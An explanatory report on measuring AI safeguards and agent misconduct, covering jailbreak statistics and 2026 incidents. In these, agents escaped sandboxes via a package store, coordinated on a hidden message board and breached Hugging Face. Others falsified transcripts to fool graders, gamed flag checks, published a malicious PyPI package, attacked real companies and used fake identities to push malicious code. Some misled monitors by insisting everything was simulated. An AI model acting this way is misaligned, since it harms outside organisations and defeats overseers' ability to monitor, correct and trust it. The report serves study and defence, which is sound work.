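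Nobody knows a red team's chance of finding a hidden weakness, but testers can check whether its methods work on a system known to be weaker. Anthropic's automated attacker did well against Opus 4.8, so an ineffective attacker alone doesn't explain the low success rate against Fable 5. The attacker could still have missed a weakness that required a different approach.

A search for attacks is also less conclusive if the safeguards respond inconsistently. If an attack works on 10% of attempts, a red-teamer may abandon it after one failure, although 29 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Fable 5's safeguards were not perfectly consistent even without an attacker. When Anthropic ran an exploit-writing benchmark, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

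On a long task, a jailbreak's inconsistency can help the defender. Suppose a jailbreak has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards at each of 30 steps. If one block ends the attempt, the attacker completes the task only about 4% of the time. If the attacker can instead go back and retry each blocked step, completing all 30 takes about 33 tries in total. The rule against rewinding in Anthropic's bounty may therefore have made a large difference. UK AISI's partial success on multi-step tasks is also less reassuring if an attacker could resume where the agent stopped.

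The meaning of a failed search also depends on what counts as a safeguard failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* explains that talking a model out of a refusal is different from defeating the separate classifier.

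The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone to comply. Anthropic said the government had given only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on July 1 after 19 days, and that Anthropic introduced a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak would be consistent with the system card, which described breaking the safeguards as extremely difficult but possible.

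A developer can also change what counts as a failure by changing its rules. Anthropic intended Fable 5 to block even routine security work, such as penetration testing. For the next version, Fable 5.1, it decided to allow some searching for vulnerabilities. An answer that would have counted as a jailbreak of Fable 5 may therefore be permitted in Fable 5.1, so fewer jailbreaks would not necessarily mean stronger safeguards.

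### Effort per failure

Since no safeguard is likely to stop every attack, developers can measure how much effort it takes to defeat one. Anthropic measures the effort, expertise and number of attempts required, and OpenAI wants finding a universal jailbreak to take considerable time and effort. Measuring effort is more informative than recording that every model eventually fails. In the 2026 competition, participants needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's automated hijacking attacks succeeded about once in 27 attempts against the previous model and about once in 480 against Astra.

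Estimates of the average time needed to find a jailbreak are very imprecise when testers find only a few. The two jailbreaks in Anthropic's public bounty took an average of about 500 hours each. If successes occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the true average is about 140 to 4,100 hours. A team that finds its only jailbreak after five days has even weaker evidence, with an interval from about a day and a half to more than six months.

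The effort needed for a jailbreak also depends on the attacker. UK AISI warned that the time it spent on Fable 5 should not be used to compare the robustness of different safeguards, because it had little time and was still adapting its methods to long agent tasks. OpenAI says its newer automated attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing, so a jailbreak that took 1,000 chip-hours last year might take fewer today even if the safeguards had not changed. Testers can avoid this problem by always using the same attacker, but an attacker that never improves will gradually become as outdated as a fixed test.

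The average also does not distinguish between finding an attack and reusing it. A jailbreak that takes 500 hours to find may take minutes to copy once someone publishes it. The harm then depends partly on how quickly the developer responds. Anthropic has promised to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

A published jailbreak may not work every time. Suppose red teams need 500 hours to find a jailbreak for each of two systems, but the first jailbreak works on half of attempts and the second on 1%. An attacker would then need an average of two attempts per success against the first system and 100 against the second. More attempts also give the developer more chances to notice, and OpenAI, for example, can restrict or ban accounts that its monitoring flags.

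In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. Gray Swan reported a similar measure for Astra, using 1,810 hijacking attacks from its competitions. The estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures account for repeated attempts, but not for new attacks that an attacker could design for Astra.

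## Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. The testers had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks, as they usually do when measuring capability, and the agents had reached the public internet. OpenAI's agents reached it by breaking out of an isolated environment, Anthropic's through a connection left open by mistake, and AISI's through one the institute had deliberately given them.

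### OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents could install software from an internal package store that had a limited internet connection. They used the store to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

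This began about two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on May 12 an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and by May 26 agents had used the store to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

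A week later, the agents' traffic knocked out the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. By the end of the next day, the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet. Axios reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs" (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents combined the credentials with previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on 41 of the company's servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to the agents only on July 20, while investigating a separate alert about agents attacking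 its own infrastructure.

Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and collaborative. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, without its usual safeguards.

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow, to find the limits of their ability. A large budget also gives a stuck agent more time to look for unintended routes.

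The attack could not have raised the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the July board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything. They concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's own grader did not check how flags were obtained. An agent that submitted its flag would have been credited with an exploit it never carried out, so a correct flag was not reliable evidence of capability.

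### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the incident. Two were staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the July board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

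OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments. When an agent had little budget left, others recruited it for experiments that were likely to ruin its run.

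The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. This was too much to read in the time, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have it analysed by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an analysis agent lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed one.

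OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It covered seven agreed questions and the period from June 26 to July 13. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, and removed some details of how it had trained and used that model. These limits affect the explanation of why the agents behaved as they did more than the basic facts, which the message board and the transcripts support independently of each other.

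The investigators also found false entries in roughly 7% of the test transcripts. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one action while they carried out another, to try to fool the automated grader. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received, or if OpenAI did not observe the same attempts.

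Testers rely on the record of a run to grade it, count harmful acts and check for cheating. If an agent can alter that record, a transcript that shows nothing wrong is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it appears.

### Anthropic's two searches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports three incidents, involving six runs, among the 141,006 runs reviewed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in a seventh run. All seven runs used capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, the company that proposed measuring the cost per success. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them with access.

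In the most damaging incident, Irregular's fictional target company had almost the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on the intended target, then found the real company's website and attacked that instead. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data and, in at least one run, apparently deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install code, because a document in the exercise suggested that the target would install a package of that name. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms that routinely check new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's database.

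In the third incident, an internal Anthropic research model searched the internet for its target machine, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model broke into another company's system, later recognised that the company was real, and stopped.

The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going. The model then broke into an outside organisation's machine. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, which ended only when the token budget ran out.

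Anthropic missed this incident in July because it searched only the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent it used for that search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which is to review the incidents independently.

For its second search, Anthropic gathered about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others that were as serious.

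This result is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. At 95% confidence, a method that found all four known cases could still be missing up to about half of all such cases. Anthropic also designed the second search after seeing the four incidents, so it may work less well on a different kind of misconduct.

Reading a sample of transcripts would almost certainly not have been enough. The six bad runs found in July were about 1 in 23,500 of those reviewed. Someone who read a random 3,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had an 88% chance of missing all six.

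### AISI's open connection

AISI's incident happened while it was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, in a total of 122 runs across seven models. The incident was not an escape, because AISI had opened the connection itself, partly so that its agents could download tools. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team found that an agent running on Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent had researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When a member of the public called the code malicious, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI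 has found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

AISI stopped the runs within an hour of an alert from general monitoring of its network, but the misconduct had begun on July 25. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

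AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them. A model that took none in nine of those runs could still take them in up to 28% of runs, at 95% confidence.

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 separate pieces of evidence. The 21% figure is also fairly uncertain. Its 95% interval would be about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent, but they were not, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub, the public site that hosted the project.

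### Why the runs cannot be counted separately

Agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests also found things that others had left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI research model found keys and code that the July attackers had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 found suspicious accounts on the real company's website, with names such as "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had created them.

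Testers normally prevent such contact by resetting the environment between runs, but AISI and Anthropic could not reset GitHub or a stranger's website. OpenAI erased the message board, but its main research model had been in training while that board existed, and the model's agents soon built another.

Seven hundred agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but most joined after reading about it on the board, so their behaviour is closer to one event than to 700. Similarly, a hundred agents behaving well before any agent has found a way onto the internet is weak evidence of what the next hundred will do once one of them has posted directions.

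The rate of misconduct also depends heavily on the conditions of the test. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five at AISI, where every agent had an open connection and a hard target. Across all the models and exercises that Anthropic reviewed in July, the rate was about 5,000 times lower. These figures describe different models and tasks, and neither measures how often a released agent would misbehave when working for a customer. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

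### Tasks with no way to finish

All three organisations report impossible or broken tasks. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. The first OpenAI agent known to have attacked the package store did so on May 8, while working on a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. At Anthropic, one target had shut down and another had become unreachable. Anthropic is also unsure whether publishing a package was an intended solution to Mythos 5's exercise. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules.

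In the usual calculations for repeated testing, a failed attempt uses time and money but has no other effect. But in these cases, agents that could not succeed by the permitted route tried others. A benchmark with many unsolvable tasks may therefore produce far more misconduct than one with difficult but solvable tasks, even with the same agent.

Some of AISI's agents acted against outsiders even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise as intended, so impossible tasks don't fully explain this behaviour.

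### Faulty tests or misaligned models

These incidents can be read as failures of the test environments. The models had been told to break into something, and the testers had failed to mark or enforce the boundary. Anthropic told its models that the internet was out of reach when it was not. AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they were forbidden to do online, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised the institute's technical report. The models also kept to their assigned goals, at least in the Anthropic and AISI cases. An author of Hugging Face's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

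The other reading is that the models were misaligned, meaning they had tendencies their developers did not want, and the faults in the tests merely exposed this. Some of the evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. One of OpenAI's agents wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized", and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined in although they recognised it as out of scope and unethical. This evidence counts against the milder account in Fortune, which appeared about a month before OpenAI and the investigators published these findings. A few agents read the same message board and refused to take part, so the environment did not force agents to join. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack did join.

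OpenAI also found the beginnings of this behaviour in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the test to copy the original and received a high reward for doing so. In a training run that had contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that probing of off-limits systems and serious unauthorised communication between agents both became more common as training went on.

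Anthropic came to put more weight on alignment when explaining its incidents. On July 30, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the agent. It argued that the models had reasonably mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation, and was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real company. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both a failure of operational security and "two alignment issues".

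In September, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", because it had based those claims on what Claude said. It now describes the two issues as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Replays of the runs contributed to this change and suggested that the newest model's decision to stop had been lucky.

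Mythos 5 concerned Anthropic most. Early in its run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could see was probably simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. To register an account, it tried to get a phone number and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Anthropic thinks a human participant would have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise.

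In AISI's test, the same model reached a slightly different conclusion. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent seems to have treated the project's developers as part of the scenario. AISI has said it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI titled its October follow-up *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*.

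The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both. A sealed environment would have prevented the Anthropic incidents, as the company says, and tighter network controls would probably have prevented those in AISI's test. But all seven models in AISI's test had the same kind of access, and almost all the misconduct came from one of them. The fault in the environment cannot explain that difference. The other models may have behaved better because they were better aligned, less capable or quicker to give up, and there were too few runs to tell which.

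In later experiments, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software used in its released products, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than a hundredth of its previous level in some tests. This suggests that ordinary users face a much smaller risk than the incident implies. But it also means that much of the good behaviour depends on instructions and software outside the model, which testers and other operators may leave out.

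Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. That seems reasonable for the most extreme acts. But impossible tasks and open internet connections are common outside laboratories, and some models still tried to get past the boundaries when Anthropic simulated ordinary programming work.

### Isolation, monitoring and task checks

All three organisations stopped some or all of their tests and made changes before resuming them. OpenAI removed the package store from the environment where its agents run and now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines. It has barred those machines from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service. It is also building tools that use its own models to attack the barriers regularly. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes. It has asked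 outside testers to block internet access by default when they use its unreleased models without full safeguards, and to check before each evaluation that the block works. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding finer network controls to its ranges.

Each organisation now also monitors agents while they work. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is introducing monitors that can flag or block actions outside the scope of a test. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring the reasoning that models write before they act. It requires this monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning with tools that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is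 false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated and the monitor also treated it that way. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic reports that its new blocking classifier catches these behaviours reliably, but it is testing the classifier on the kind of incident that led to its design.

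Anthropic and AISI have also changed how they check tasks. Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that each challenge can be solved in principle and to state which targets and actions are allowed. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route.

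Such checks are difficult for the hardest tests. AISI's Zero Energy range has no planted route, so nobody could be sure it had a solution until an agent found one. The model then has to cope with a task it may be unable to finish. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured hacking exercise that no model can solve within the rules.

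## Replaying and simulating the incidents

A recorded incident shows what an agent did once. To learn what it would usually have done, investigators can restart the model partway through the recording and let it continue many times. They can also simulate the whole situation and run the agent from the beginning. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and AISI used both methods on the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the attacks that began in Irregular's exercises, and two reports published on October 23 cover AISI's test.

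Anthropic calls the first method resampling. The investigators cut the transcript at a chosen point and give the model everything before the cut, as though it had just happened. The model writes its next step, and the investigators repeat the process from the same cut. Another language model reads the continuations and records whether the agent took the harmful action. Continuations last one step or several. In the longer ones, a Claude model makes up the output of each command, so nothing reaches a real machine.

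Investigators can also edit the transcript before restarting the agent from it. If the agent attacks less often after they add evidence that the target is real, that evidence probably caused the change, because the rest of the transcript is the same. Reading the model's reasoning can't establish this, since the reasoning may omit or misstate the cause of the behaviour.

Replays estimate how likely an agent is to attack once it has reached a particular point with a particular history. They do not measure how likely a fresh run is to reach that point. The chance of an attack from that point in a fresh run is the product of these two probabilities. If an agent attacks nearly every time it reaches a situation that arises once in 20,000 runs, it will attack from that situation in about one fresh run in 20,000.

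### The agent that stopped once

In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model lost its target, reached the internet and broke into another company's system. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. Anthropic restarted the model from this point many times and let it take up to ten actions each time. It backed off in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original run was a poor guide to what the model would usually do there.

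The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have a roughly even chance of stopping within 120 actions and a 95% chance within about 530. But if a model that decides to continue once tends to decide the same way again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Anthropic then edited the transcript, or wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning for it.

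| Change before the replay | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Details of the real company made to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the situation is real | 100% |

The 100% result shows that the model would stop if it concluded that the target was real, but not that evidence would lead it to that conclusion. Anthropic also replayed an earlier part of the run, in which the model had tested whether the internet it could see was real and wrongly decided that it was a simulation. The model made the same mistake in 75% of those replays, so the mistake was typical, unlike its later decision to stop.

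In a different edit, Anthropic told the agent that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started when it discovered that its target was down. In replays that started later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. An exit command might well have prevented this attack, although Anthropic tested it on only one transcript.

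### Evidence, permission and momentum

Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package on PyPI, responded differently to evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic restarted it just before it committed to publishing the package and added such evidence, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. A single line stating outright that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica did stop it from uploading the package by its original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

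Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to being told that it lacked permission than to signs that its target was real. The model already accepted that the target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays, and in 67% after Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business was years old. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and almost all of the remaining activity was reading rather than changing anything. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. An investigator who had tested only signs of realism could have concluded that nothing would deter this model.

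The timing of a warning also made a large difference. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns had followed it. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model continues a course of action because it has already started it. This complicates every replay, because the model starts with a history of misconduct that may make further misconduct more likely.

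The problem is worse when investigators put a different model into the same transcript. At the decision point in Mythos 5's run, Mythos 5 held back on its next turn in about 23% of replays, the newer Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. But at a decision point in the internal research model's run, Opus 5 almost never held back. Both newer models were continuing a transcript that they might never have produced themselves. Anthropic accepts that such replays may not predict how these models would behave in a run of their own.

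Thousands of replays can also look like more evidence than they are. In one experiment, Anthropic paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might cause real harm. Anthropic warned that asking again at the same points would add little precision, because answers from the same point are highly correlated. Suppose investigators ask 100 times at each of 20 points, and answers from the same point have a correlation of 0.5. By the usual rough correction, the 2,000 answers are worth about 40 independent ones. A million answers from those 20 points would still be worth about 40, so the investigators would need more points, preferably from more transcripts.

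Anthropic's warning was about questions, but the same reasoning applies to the 5.5% figure. More replays from action 1,238 would make the estimate for that moment more precise, but they wouldn't show how often the model would back off elsewhere.

### Two studies of AISI's incident

In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) summarises the follow-up investigation. The underlying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes a variant of resampling suited to very long runs. When a transcript grows too long for the model to read, the software replaces it with the model's own summary. The investigators restarted Mythos 5 from one of these summaries, at a point just before it submitted the malicious code.

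The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly suggested that the project's maintainer was fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral wording, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. In some replays the model continued its task with simulated tools for up to 50 turns, and in others the investigators asked it about the situation.

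With about four statements added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 added, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays, so a tester who had only questioned the model would have been quite wrong about what it was about to do. It usually stopped only when the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the 95% interval for that rate is wide, from about 3% to 31%.

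Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though its size depended on the question. When the investigators asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of seven models often said yes in circumstances where they also attacked. Only three showed a clear gap when asked whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them most. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 12% it cited the date being 2026. The investigators saw no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded this habit, but they had no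 access to the training data that could confirm it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one transcript in depth and covers the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Their agreement deserves some weight, but less than two independent findings would, because they studied the same incident and discussed their findings with each other as they worked.

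### Starting again from the beginning

In a full simulation, the agent starts a new task instead of inheriting a history. A second model, called the auditor, simulates the computers, websites and people the agent encounters. Anthropic used an imitation of the internet to build a hacking exercise that the agent could solve only by leaving the permitted area. It ran each model 150 times and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

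Järviniemi and colleagues used a similar tool to create 100 scenarios. Their agents started with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking task, and the researchers recorded how far each agent went towards attacking an uninvolved party through its software. The last stage was trying to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | Järviniemi and colleagues: attempted delivery of malicious code |
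|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

If the runs are independent, Anthropic's figures give 95% intervals of about 75% to 88% for Mythos 5 and about 24% to 39% for Opus 5. Mythos 5 is plainly worse than the others on this test, but the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

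The choice of test affects the measured rate far more than chance does. Mythos 5.1's rate was about a hundred times higher in Anthropic's simulation than in AISI's. The two results are compatible because Anthropic counted many kinds of harm, while AISI's figure covers only the final stage of one kind of attack. The scenarios and auditors also differed. Mythos 5 came out worst in both simulations, so that finding is fairly robust. However, neither percentage can be applied to other settings.

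Anthropic advises caution about its absolute rates. Its auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Nobody knows how often an impossible task with unclear permissions occurs in real use. The setting was also fake, and in every harmful run the model had expressed a belief that it was at least partly so. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided the people were bots or actors. If clumsy messages from the auditor revealed the simulation, attacking it is less alarming than attacking a real company.

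A rate of zero needs to be interpreted as carefully as a high one. In AISI's simulations, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that doing so would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so its rate might rise if the attack were easier. For Opus 5.5, 300 runs without an attempt would put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence if the runs were independent, but they were three runs of each of 100 scenarios. If runs of the same scenario always end the same way, there are only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit is 3%.

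The 8% figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model reasoned at such length that it ran out of room before reaching the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

Anthropic simulated two other situations. In one, agents had ordinary programming work that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The company describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do this, but the older Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate, 70%, in Anthropic's own chart.

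The other simulation was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, with a message board where earlier agents had left directions. None of the eight production models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. The interval around that figure, 26% to 52%, is about what 50 runs would give. If Anthropic also ran each production model about 50 times, the absence of attacks only rules out rates above about 6%. The comparison still shows that the simulation can provoke the attack in a model disposed to carry it out.

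### How often agents cheat

The incidents grew out of attempts to finish a task by forbidden means, and most such attempts are much less dramatic. In July 2026, AISI published a study of cheating in its cyber tests, covering behaviour such as looking up published solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the test software for answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

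The rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子's (2026) Chinese account of the study in *最新安全评估报告*. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 and GPT-5.5 in 54. The differences between those three could be due to chance. AISI reviews runs by hand before it publishes capability scores, to make sure cheating has not affected the scores.

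In December, Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8%, and two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Neon and Hydrogen, had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, and that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

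Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, at least between the top and bottom of the list. But an average over scenarios can hide a problem concentrated in one of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario, and never on the other 24, would also score 0.8%. Because these are ordinary tasks, a low score is only indirect evidence of how an agent would behave on an unsolvable hacking exercise with its safeguards off.

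### When the model recognises the test

Another weakness of simulations is that a model may behave differently because it can tell that it is in one, an ability called evaluation awareness. This can bias a test in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more freely than it would in reality, which makes it look worse. If it suspects that somebody is testing its conduct, it may behave better than usual.

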